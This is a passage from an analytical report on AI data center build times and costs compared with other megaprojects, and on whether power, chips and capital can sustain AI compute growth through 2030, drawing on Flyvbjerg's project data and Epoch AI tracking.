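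Power equipment offers fewer opportunities to use small, repeatable units. A developer can install several small turbines instead of one large one, usually at some cost in efficiency, and can add batteries or solar panels in small steps. Small modular reactors are an attempt to build nuclear power in smaller units too. Schmidt told Roberts that, in an ideal world, these designs would move reactors from the worst corner of the grid to somewhere near the middle. Even then they would be more like wind turbines than solar panels, and companies would have to build many copies of one design before anyone could measure how fast its costs fall.

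## Do AI data centers run late and over budget like other megaprojects?

AI data centers have run late, but so far by months rather than years. In November 2025 Epoch AI named five American campuses that would probably pass a gigawatt in 2026, and they missed the dates Epoch projected by two to eleven months. As a share of total construction time, these delays are typical of roads or wind farms and much smaller than those of nuclear plants. Whether the campuses went over budget is unknown, because the companies haven't published figures that would show it.

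### How late and how costly is normal?

Flyvbjerg took five years to assemble his first set of 258 projects, published in 2002. By the time of his interview with Barnard, in *How Big Things Get Done*, the database had grown to more than 16,000. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, the projects come from 136 countries and go back to 1910, and 91.5% of them went over budget, over schedule or both. Flyvbjerg told Barnard that about 48% kept to their budget, 8% kept to both budget and schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. About 40% therefore kept to their budget but finished late.

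The cost figures below come from *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026), where costs could be compared for 11,011 of the projects. The schedule figures come from *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2019), which uses an older, smaller sample compiled for an inquiry into a Canadian dam.

| Project type | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget | Average schedule overrun |
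|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 65% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | 37% | 42–44% |
| IT | 73% | 18% | – |
| Buildings | 58% | 28% | – |
| Rail | 39% | 27% | 48% |
| Fossil-fuel power | 18% | 15% | 36% |
| Roads | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Wind power | 12% | 7% | 22% |
| Electricity transmission | 8% | 4% | 8% |
| Solar power | 1% | 2% | 0% |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues remove inflation and measure overruns from the final decision to build. Earlier estimates are usually lower, so starting from them would make the overruns look larger. The best-performing project types also have the fewest cases, with only 41 solar projects and 50 transmission projects in the cost data. The researchers think their sample may look better than reality, since organizations that keep good records tend to manage projects well. But some of the data come from auditors, who have reason to look hardest at projects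 in trouble, and that would make the sample look worse than reality.

A separate Boston University study of 662 energy projects, built in 83 countries between 1936 and 2024, ranks the technologies in much the same order. The average project cost 40% more than planned and took almost two years longer, according to Hurley's report for the university. pv magazine lists average cost overruns of 102.5% for nuclear power, 36.7% for hydroelectric projects and 5.2% for wind, while solar and transmission projects finished slightly under budget. Nuclear plants ran 35 months late and hydroelectric projects 27, compared with about a month at most for solar and transmission. Flyvbjerg's cost overrun for dams is twice Boston University's, so the order of the technologies is more reliable than any single percentage.

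According to Power Magazine, the projects in the Boston study cost a total of $1.358 trillion against budgets of $812 billion. That is an overrun of about two-thirds, well above the 40% for the average project, so the projects with bigger budgets must have overrun by a larger percentage. The risk of rising costs was also significantly higher for projects above 1,561 megawatts. Some planned AI campuses will draw more power than that, although a data center's power demand doesn't indicate how hard it is to build in the same way a power plant's output does.

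### Fat tails

The average overrun is a poor guide to the worst cases. Most project types have a fat tail, meaning that extreme overruns are far more common than a bell curve would predict. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe the tail with a Pareto distribution, in which the share of projects that cost more than x times their estimate is proportional to x^(−α), so a smaller α means a fatter tail.

For solar, wind, transmission and pipeline projects, α is 2.63. About one in six projects in that tail that reach a given multiple of their budget go on to reach twice that multiple, because 2^(−2.63) is about 0.16. For all other projects α is 0.97, and about half go on to double again. When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average. The sample average doesn't stabilize as more projects are added, because sooner or later one will have an overrun large enough to pull it up again. A reserve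 based on the average overrun therefore gives a planner little protection.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that projects made from standard units, which they call "modular natives", carry a fundamentally different kind of risk. The evidence for this is weaker than the two values of α suggest. Nobody has a good measure of modularity, so the researchers put the four project types with the smallest overruns into the modular group, which guaranteed that the group's overruns would be small. More than half of the projects in the other group are IT projects, whose overruns have an unusually fat tail.

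### Optimism and strategic misrepresentation

Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that 77% of the dams they studied went over budget, and the average overrun has not changed in 60 years. Random estimating mistakes would not produce this pattern, because they would make some projects cheaper than planned and others more expensive, and planners would gradually learn to correct them. Flyvbjerg and Budzier instead blame optimism, as in the planning fallacy, and strategic misrepresentation, in which planners win approval with an estimate they know is too low. According to strategy+business, Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, openly described this tactic as digging a hole so big that the only option is to find the money to fill it.

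Overruns can also arise without bias. If a government picks the proposal with the lowest estimated cost, it will tend to pick one whose planners happened to guess too low.

Technology companies mostly spend their own money or their investors', so they have less need than a government minister to disguise a project's cost. But they have reason to announce early completion dates, which can attract customers, staff and capital. They may also be prone to optimism, because they often describe their campuses as unprecedented, and people who think their project is unique have little reason to check how similar ones turned out. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg et al. (2025) had people rate how unique their projects were on a scale of 1 to 10. Each extra point was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher.

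### IT projects have the fattest tail

Computing is not a safe reference class for every purpose, because although most IT projects roughly keep to their budgets, a minority go far over. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) found that the typical public-sector IT project had no cost overrun, though it took 24% longer than planned. But about 18% of IT projects go more than 50% over budget, and strategy+business gives their average overrun as 447%. The average for all IT projects is 73%, so this 18% accounts for the entire average overrun, and the other 82% must have finished roughly 10% under budget on average.

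Nuclear plants go more than 50% over budget three times as often as IT projects, but the average overrun among those plants is 204%, according to figures quoted in *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy* (Friedemann). *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 project types and found that IT had the fattest tail and was the only one with a tail exponent (α) of 1 or less. Averages from such data are unstable. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) reported an average overrun of 27% in 1,471 projects, while Flyvbjerg's newer figure of 73% comes from 5,360. The samples may differ in other ways, but a fat tail alone would produce jumps like this.

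*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) suggests that dependence between components causes IT cost overruns. In the paper's simulation, a fault in one component can force changes in others that rely on it, and occasionally these changes spread through much of the system. The model by McNerney and colleagues explains slow progress in engines and aircraft by the same kind of dependence.

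The computing-like class is therefore safe for some questions and not for others. The cost of a calculation has fallen steadily for decades, but a hospital that replaces its records system is still taking on one of the riskiest kinds of project in the database. An early version of the research, reported by eWeek, found a low risk of overruns in hardware infrastructure and a high risk in software. Filling a hall with racks of chips is mostly hardware work, while making a bank's old systems work with AI agents is mostly software work, so the risk of software overruns matters more for forecasts of how widely people will use AI than for forecasts of data centers.

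### What the AI campuses delivered

Epoch AI tracks the largest campuses using satellite images, permits, company filings and public statements. It now reports their IT power, the electricity available to the computers. Its November 2025 forecasts were for total power, which includes cooling and is typically about 1.3 times IT power (nearly 1.5 times at Abilene). The fourth column of the table adjusts for this difference.

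| Campus | Company's plan | Epoch AI's forecast, November 2025 | Outcome or latest estimate | IT power, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 30 buildings, 2.2 GW | 1 GW in January 2026 | March 2026 | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (xAI) | Built in 12 months | 1 GW in February 2026 | By June 2026 | 1,246 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | – | About 1 GW in March 2026 | Complete in June 2026 at about 0.8 GW | 636 MW |
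| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | 1 GW, online in 2026 | 1 GW in May 2026 | April 2027 | 676 MW |
| Abilene, Texas (OpenAI) | 1.2 GW | 1 GW in July 2026 | November 2026 | 824 MW |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | First building in early 2026 | First phase in March 2026 | April 2026 | 369 MW |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | Up to 5 GW over several years | First phase in January 2028 | End of 2028 | None |

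The first five campuses took an average of 18% longer than forecast, counting from the first clearing of land. That is close to the figures for roads and wind farms. The overrun was about 9% at New Carlisle and Fairwater Atlanta, 15% at Abilene, 22% at Prometheus and 33% at Colossus 2.

This makes the campuses look better than they should, because the forecasts came late, when some of the buildings were already running. Flyvbjerg's schedule figures start from the decision to build, when far more can still go wrong. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected an average remaining wait of under five months, but the average is turning out to be more than nine. The five campuses are also a favorable selection, since Epoch AI named them for being close to a gigawatt. However, these were an outsider's forecasts, and the companies may have expected later dates.

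Abilene, the first site of OpenAI's Stargate program, has the best-documented history. Crews began clearing land at the end of May 2024, and the first building was running 16 months later, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. In mid-April 2026 Epoch AI thought that four of the eight buildings were running. A few days later Oracle, which owns the chips, implied in a post that only two were, and Epoch AI then moved its estimated completion date for the last two buildings from July to November (*Changelog*). In September Oracle told investors that it had delivered six buildings with 618 megawatts. It gave no date for the other two, and Epoch AI's November estimate is based on the pace of the earlier ones.

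xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is the fastest builder. It put its first Colossus in a disused appliance factory, as Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* notes, and so didn't need to put up a new building before installing the 100,000 chips. For Colossus 2 it bought a warehouse. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported that the site had 200 megawatts after six months and that a gigawatt might follow in another three. It took about nine. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the milestones partly from the stock-market filing of SpaceX, the parent company, and puts the site at 946 megawatts of IT power in June 2026. Even with the delay, xAI had needed only about 16 months from clearing land, and by Epoch AI's latest ranking the site is the largest in the world.

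Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that Prometheus would come online in 2026, and ITPro's *Meta working on a 5GW data center to supercharge AI infrastructure* described it as a one-gigawatt cluster. Part of it has been running since 2025, so Meta met the date if partial operation counts, but Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* doesn't project a full gigawatt of IT power until mid-2028. Meta housed many of the computers in large weatherproof tents to save time, but in August 2026 twelve completed tents in the northern part of the site were still waiting for gas-fired power plants.

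Hyperion has the same problem on a larger scale. In September 2026, three of its nine buildings were complete and several others were nearly complete, but the site had no power for computing. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* now ties the first phase to gas turbines that the local utility expects to have running by the end of 2028. In June, Epoch AI still expected the campus to open at the start of 2028. At both Meta sites, the buildings have gone up as quickly as warehouses, but the opening dates have depended on the power plants.

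Microsoft announced its Wisconsin campus in May 2024. Construction Digital's *Microsoft’s AI Megasite* gave early 2026 as the opening date for the first building, which opened in mid-April. Microsoft (2026) says it finished the building ahead of schedule. It is unclear whether the next stage is late. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* reports that in March 2025 Microsoft expected to complete the southern buildings by late 2026, but Microsoft now says the second facility will be complete in 2028. That is a delay of more than a year if both dates refer to the same building. They may refer to different ones, because Epoch AI saw a nearly finished shell in May 2026, and Microsoft was still describing work on foundations a month later. Microsoft has also redesigned the rest of the campus, and Epoch AI's completion date for the whole campus has moved from September 2027 to May 2028.

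New Carlisle's completion is hard to date because a campus can be called "operational" before all its buildings are running. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) reported that the campus "became fully operational in October 2025". According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, seven of about 30 planned buildings were running at that point. By October 2026, 18 were running, and Epoch AI expects the rest in March 2028.

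### Did they cost more than planned?

It isn't yet possible to tell from public data whether AI data centers run late and over budget like other megaprojects. Epoch AI publishes a cost for each campus, such as $31.2 billion for Abilene and $39.3 billion for New Carlisle so far. But all seven campuses in the table work out at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so Epoch AI evidently multiplies capacity by a standard rate. An overrun wouldn't show up in figures calculated that way.

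Company budgets don't help much either, because they often cover different things. The $11 billion that Amazon announced for New Carlisle is less than a third of Epoch AI's figure, which includes the computers. The tracking site TensorFeed lists Hyperion as a $10 billion project in December 2024 and a $27 billion joint venture in October 2025. The increase could be an overrun, but it could equally mean that Meta decided to build something bigger. Applying Flyvbjerg's measure would require the budget on the day a company committed to the project and the final cost of the same buildings.

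### Announcements that were never firm plans

Flyvbjerg's figures cover projects that someone has decided to build, and many AI data center announcements come before that decision. Zuckerberg said Hyperion "will be able to scale up to 5GW over several years". This statement describes how much capacity the site might have and sets no date, so it would be hard for Meta to break it as a promise. Epoch AI has found plans for about 2.1 gigawatts of IT power there by the end of 2029.

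The $500 billion Stargate program has made progress, but parts of it appear to be behind schedule. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found work under way at all seven American sites in April 2026 and expected more than nine gigawatts by 2029, but only Abilene had any power online. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand that site to 2.1 gigawatts, and Microsoft took over the adjacent land. OpenAI had also said that sites in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio, could reach a combined 1.5 gigawatts by 2027. Epoch AI expects the Milam County site to be finished at the end of 2028 and found no large data center under construction in Lordstown.

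Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan to build data centers with Fluidstack in November 2025. The Real Deal's *Anthropic lines up $50B data center spree as AI land rush accelerates* (2025) reported that the first sites, in Texas and New York, would open in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows Anthropic's Lake Mariner site in New York State growing from 42 to 210 megawatts at the end of October 2026. If Lake Mariner is part of the plan, Anthropic met its first deadline, though with a small part of the promised capacity.

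When a company abandons an expansion, nobody records it as late, so the remaining projects overstate how reliably companies deliver what they announce. A forecaster who starts from announcements should therefore first discount the total for plans that will never go ahead, and then allow for delays to the rest.

### A campus planned for 24 months

Suppose a company commits itself to a new campus and plans to finish it in 24 months. That is a reasonable plan by current standards, in line with Epoch AI's build times and within the 18 to 36 months that FutureSearch's *How many gigawatts of total AI data center capacity will OpenAI have* gives as typical. The simplest reference-class forecast multiplies the planned time by one plus the average schedule overrun:

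expected time = planned time × (1 + average schedule overrun)

The campus, planned to take 24 months, would take about 40 (24 × 1.65 = 39.6) if it ran as late as nuclear plants do, and would open on time if it kept to its schedule as well as solar farms do.

Buildings would be the most natural comparison for data centers, but Flyvbjerg's published schedule figures leave them out. Rail projects and dams provide a rough estimate, because the average cost overrun for buildings (58%) lies between those for rail (39%) and dams (75%). Rail projects ran 48% late and dams 42–44%, so 45% is a plausible schedule overrun for buildings.

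| If delays resemble those of | Share of past projects that ran late | A 24-month campus takes |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | 93% | 40 months |
| Buildings (stand-in) | About 80% | 35 months |
| Fossil-fuel power plants | 76% | 33 months |
| Wind farms | 64% | 29 months |
| Solar farms | 22% | 24 months |

The five AI campuses ran 18% late on average, which would give 28 months. Five sites, measured against forecasts made late in the project, are too little evidence to rule out 33 or 35 months. They are evidence against 40 months as a typical result, because even Colossus 2, which had the largest percentage delay of the five, had only half that of the average nuclear plant.

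Different parts of a campus may belong to different reference classes. If the buildings are finished as reliably as a solar farm but depend on a new gas plant for power, a delay at the plant also delays the computers. In that case, judging by the Meta sites, a developer who plans 24 months for both should expect about 33. A campus with a ready grid connection could have a much shorter delay.

These are averages, and a few very late projects pull them up. The average dam ran 42% late, but the median dam ran only 27% late. A project planned for 24 months would take 34 months with the average delay and 30 with the median. A forecaster who wants a date that the project has an even chance of meeting should use the median, while a company that has promised the capacity to a customer needs to allow for more than the average delay.

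A campus that opens 16 months late falls far behind its rivals, because at the ten-month doubling time given earlier, the record for power at a single site roughly triples in that period. But if every new campus ran 16 months late, total capacity would still grow at the same rate, just 16 months behind plan. Growth would slow only if delays kept getting longer, which could happen as campuses outgrow the available power.

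The record also depends on when sites actually opened, so the ten-month trend already includes past delays. Extending the trend and then adding 18% or 65% for lateness counts the usual delays twice. The correction belongs in forecasts that start from the companies' own schedules.

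## Can electricity, chips and capital keep AI computing growing?

AI computing can probably keep growing through 2030, but it can't keep up its recent pace much longer than that. Much of the growth has come from AI taking a larger share of the world's advanced chips, electricity and investment, and those shares can't exceed 100%. Power and memory are already scarce enough to delay some projects. Even so, total AI computing has grown faster than a careful forecast from 2024 assumed.

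### A forecast made in 2024

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether developers could keep making their largest training runs four times bigger every year. At that pace, the largest run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10^29 floating-point operations (FLOP), 10,000 times as many as training OpenAI's GPT-4 took. It considered four possible obstacles and estimated the largest run that each would allow. It counted chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

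| Constraint | Available by 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 1 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delay | – | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

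The power a training run needs depends on its size, the efficiency of its chips and how long it lasts. Epoch AI started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,000 H100s. Each chip needed about 1,700 watts including cooling and other equipment, or 27 megawatts in all. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

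To see whether one developer could get that much, Epoch AI assumed that American data center capacity would grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of the AI capacity and devoted 80% of its share to one training run, that run would get about 8 gigawatts.

Epoch AI estimated the limit from chip supply in a similar way. It assumed that production would grow by 30% to 100% a year, added up the chips made by 2030, and took the fraction that one developer could use for training. Its median estimate was that these chips would allow a training run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP.

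Data limits a run because a larger model needs more text to learn from. By a common rule, developers should train a model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. With D tokens, the largest sensible model has D/20 parameters, and training it takes

6 × D × D/20 = 0.3 × D² operations

The indexed web holds roughly 500 trillion tokens, enough for a training run of about 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP. The compute for such a run grows with the square of the data, so doubling the data quadruples the compute. Epoch AI's range is very wide mainly because nobody knows how much images and video can add to text.

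Communication delay limits training because a model learns from one batch of data before starting the next. If data centers across the United States need 110 milliseconds to exchange the results of each batch, they could process about 240 million batches in 300 days. With 60 million tokens per batch, the formula above gives a limit of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Delays between chips inside a data center set a somewhat lower limit, because data has to pass through a model's layers in order.

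Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to be the first obstacle and chips the second, and left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

### How the forecast compares with late 2026

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* covers the total capacity of all AI chips, old and new. The big cloud companies' capital spending has grown more slowly than computing power, at about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most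 AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| Quantity | Growth per year | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest language-model training runs | 5× since 2020 | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| Computing power of new AI chips | 2.5× since 2024 | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Total AI computing capacity | 3.3× since 2022 | Emberson, undated |
| Total AI computing capacity, latest year | 2.6× | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
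| Record computing capacity at one site | 3.3× since August 2024 | Epoch AI, June 2026 |
| Record power capacity at one site | 2.3× since mid-2024 | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| Cloud companies' capital spending | 1.7× | Epoch AI, May 2026 |

Training runs were at first ahead of the forecast. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the fourfold trend implied only about 2 × 10^26. Reaching 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030 would take another 400-fold increase. Training compute would have to grow threefold a year from Grok 4's release, or about 4.5-fold a year from the end of 2026 if nobody has done a larger run since Grok 4. Developers disclose too little about their recent models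 for outsiders to know whether anyone has.

The forecast now looks too cautious on power and chips. It put the power capacity of American AI data centers at 30 gigawatts in 2030, a level that Epoch AI now thinks they could reach by late 2027. By its estimate, the world would need about 100 million H100-equivalents for a developer with a fifth of them to carry out the 2030 run. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If capacity keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 100 million in 2027.

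The forecast may have overestimated the share one developer would control. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, compared with the one-third share of AI power forecast for the best-supplied company.

Nobody has yet tested the other two constraints, data and delay. The lowest estimate of the data limit is about 120 times larger than Grok 4's training run, and the lowest estimate of the delay limit is 6,000 times larger.

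### Electricity

The cost of a power plant is a small obstacle for AI developers. In 2024 Epoch AI put the cost of a gas plant without carbon capture at about $900 per kilowatt, while the H100s that use a kilowatt cost about $17,000. Paying double for the plant would raise the combined cost by about 5%.

Time is the bigger problem. When Epoch AI made its forecast, new power plants in the United States waited an average of five years for a grid connection. Transmission lines took about ten years to complete, and large transformers took up to two years to arrive. In October 2025 Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella, as quoted by the investor Tunguz, described the possible result as "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in".

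Many developers have responded by planning their own power plants. Epoch AI had expected campuses above about 3 gigawatts to rely on the grid, because recent power stations of that size had taken around five years to build. However, Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centers. It projects that renewables will supply less than 20% of the energy from currently proposed dedicated power by 2032.

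Most of those 177 gigawatts are still only planned. The United States added an average of 25 gigawatts of gas power a year from 2000 to 2010, and at that rate the planned plants would take seven years to build. Three companies (GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi) make most of the world's large gas turbines, so developers are competing for the output of a few factories. On-site plants don't have to wait for a grid connection, but they still need turbines, transformers and often a new gas pipeline. Meta's Hyperion campus has finished buildings but no power for its computers, because its power plant is not ready yet.

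Local opposition could further slow the growth of AI computing. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a Gallup poll from March 2026 in which 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area. It also cites a government-backed projection that data centers will use 6.7% to 12% of the country's electricity by 2028, up from 4.4% in 2023. At 12%, they would compete with households and factories for power far more visibly than they do now.

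### Chips

Manufacturers cut an AI chip's processor from a silicon wafer and then join it to high-bandwidth memory, a step called advanced packaging. The two million H100 chips Nvidia was expected to sell in 2024 needed only about 5% of the relevant wafer capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. According to Epoch AI, packaging and memory limited production instead.

TSMC could expand packaging capacity fairly quickly. Capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to a projected 34,000 at the end of 2024, and TSMC planned to increase it by 60% a year through 2026. If it kept to that plan, capacity will reach about 87,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, nearly six times the 2023 level.

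Memory supply has been harder to expand. Manufacturers made more high-bandwidth memory in 2024 largely by converting production lines that had made ordinary memory, which probably contributed to the later shortage of both. The blogger Alderson found that the price of one type of ordinary memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, and prices rose further in 2026. Alderson expects the shortage to ease substantially in 2028, when new factories open. In February 2026, Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan also named 2028, according to Tunguz.

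Chip factories take years to build and equip. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. From 2014 to 2023, TSMC's capital spending grew by about 15% a year and its wafer capacity by about 8%. Epoch AI estimated that if TSMC raised spending by 50% a year, capacity might grow by 27% a year. That is still far below the growth in AI computing, so to sustain that growth, AI chips have to take a larger share of the wafers, or each wafer has to yield more computing power.

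Chip shipments and the power of each chip can grow at the same time. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, up 65% from the quarter before. The newer chips were also more powerful, so the total computing power shipped doubled.

### Plenty of power but too few chips

China has the opposite problem from Meta. It is building power plants on a vast scale, which could help it narrow the gap with the United States (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). But American export controls have left Chinese companies short of advanced chips.

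In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power from the size and number of its cooling units, and estimated its chips from Huawei's sales. The site has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (plausible range 36,000 to 141,000). SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much.

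The gap in power is smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's IT power at 170 megawatts, between a fifth and a sixth of what Colossus 2 had in June. The rest of the gap in computing comes from the chips, since Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt.

Extra electricity could in principle make up for inefficient chips, but only if there are enough chips. To match Colossus 2, Huawei would need about 2.4 gigawatts, which China might be able to supply. But Huawei would also need about 1.5 million of its Ascend 910C chips, and it had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026.

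One site can't represent a whole country, but the national figures show the same pattern. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. It expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, but it also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying these ratios gives an overall gap in computing power that would shrink only from about 200-fold to about 100-fold. China's electricity will matter more if its chip makers catch up.

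### Capital

AI companies have had little trouble raising money so far. Nvidia's quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion in November 2026, double that of a year earlier, and about 93% of it came from data centers (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

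The big cloud companies used to pay for most of this from their profits. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Further growth in spending therefore depends more on lenders. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England warned in late November that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread.

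Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Anthropic's revenue was under $9 billion a year when it announced its $50 billion building program, and Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for it. About $15 billion pays for data centers, and the other $34.5 billion pays for Google chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the debt, and the lenders can claim the equipment if the payments stop.

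But Broadcom, which profits from selling the chips, guaranteed most of that debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed portion, which also gets repaid first, and demanded 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. Only 13% of the money for the chips came from lenders willing to rely on Anthropic and the equipment alone. The case shows that a fast-growing company can borrow enormous sums while its suppliers are healthy, but not what would happen if AI revenue fell short for Anthropic, Broadcom and Google at the same time. The Bank worries about that kind of spreading trouble.

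The Information disagrees with Epoch AI and calls capital the primary bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. Building that much could cost around $7 trillion. The evidence so far favors Epoch AI, since finished buildings have stood without power while lenders kept funding new ones. However, lenders can change their minds in a week, whereas a turbine shortage builds up over years, so finance could tighten much faster than the other constraints.

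### Growth from a larger share and growth from better chips

New AI computing power has been growing by about 150% a year, though a Stanford course page concludes that the supply of compute can grow by only 15%. Its argument is that usable compute grows only as fast as its slowest-growing input, and it puts growth in energy capacity at 15% a year. But AI started with such a small share of the world's electricity that its use could grow many times over while the total hardly changed, and better chips did more computing per watt.

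AI computing can be written as

computing power = total resources × AI's share × computing power per unit of resources

The resources here could be money, electricity or wafers. Suppose total spending stays fixed, and AI's share of it rises from 1% to 30% in five years and then stays there. Suppose also that chips give 49% more computing per dollar every year, as they have since 2023.

| | Start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
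|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of spending | 1% | 30% | 30% |
| Computing power per dollar (start = 1) | 1 | 7.3 | 54 |
| AI computing power (start = 1) | 1 | 220 | 1,600 |
| Yearly growth over the previous five years | – | 2.9× | 1.5× |

For the first five years, the rising share of resources and the better chips together nearly triple computing power every year. After that, growth drops to 49% a year because only the chips contribute, though they keep improving at the same rate. For the share to keep rising at its old rate, it would have to reach 900% by the tenth year. Even raising it to 100% would give only a one-time 3.3-fold increase in computing power. A forecaster who extended the trend of the first five years for another five would expect about 48,000 times the original computing power instead of 1,600.

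Individual AI companies also can't keep increasing their compute faster than the world total indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they had 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they couldn't grow much faster than the total. Some of their growth already comes from taking over existing capacity, which adds nothing to the world's supply. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2.

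AI's share of the world economy is still small, which leaves more room to grow. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. But a rise to 30% is hard to imagine, because the world invests only about a quarter of its output in total, including houses, roads and factories.

Fourfold growth would reach that barrier quickly. With chips improving by 49% a year, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year for new computing power to quadruple annually. If spending started at $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of world output. Epoch AI thinks growth like this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

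AI computing power could keep growing even if spending or the power supply did not. If spending stayed flat, companies would still add new chips every year, and each year's chips would be better than the last. If the power supply stayed flat, replacing old chips with new ones could still raise computing power by about 40% a year, the rate at which AI chips have become more energy-efficient. These gains depend on chips continuing to improve, and the jump in memory prices has made further improvement in computing power per dollar less certain.

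### Higher prices bring more supply

The usual reply to warnings about shortages is that high prices end them. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, and the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026. High prices encourage chip makers to build factories and power companies to reopen old plants, and they attract competitors. Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion on quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, so rivals such as Google have plenty of room to undercut it. If competition removed all of that profit, Nvidia's chips would cost less than half as much, even with no improvement in engineering.

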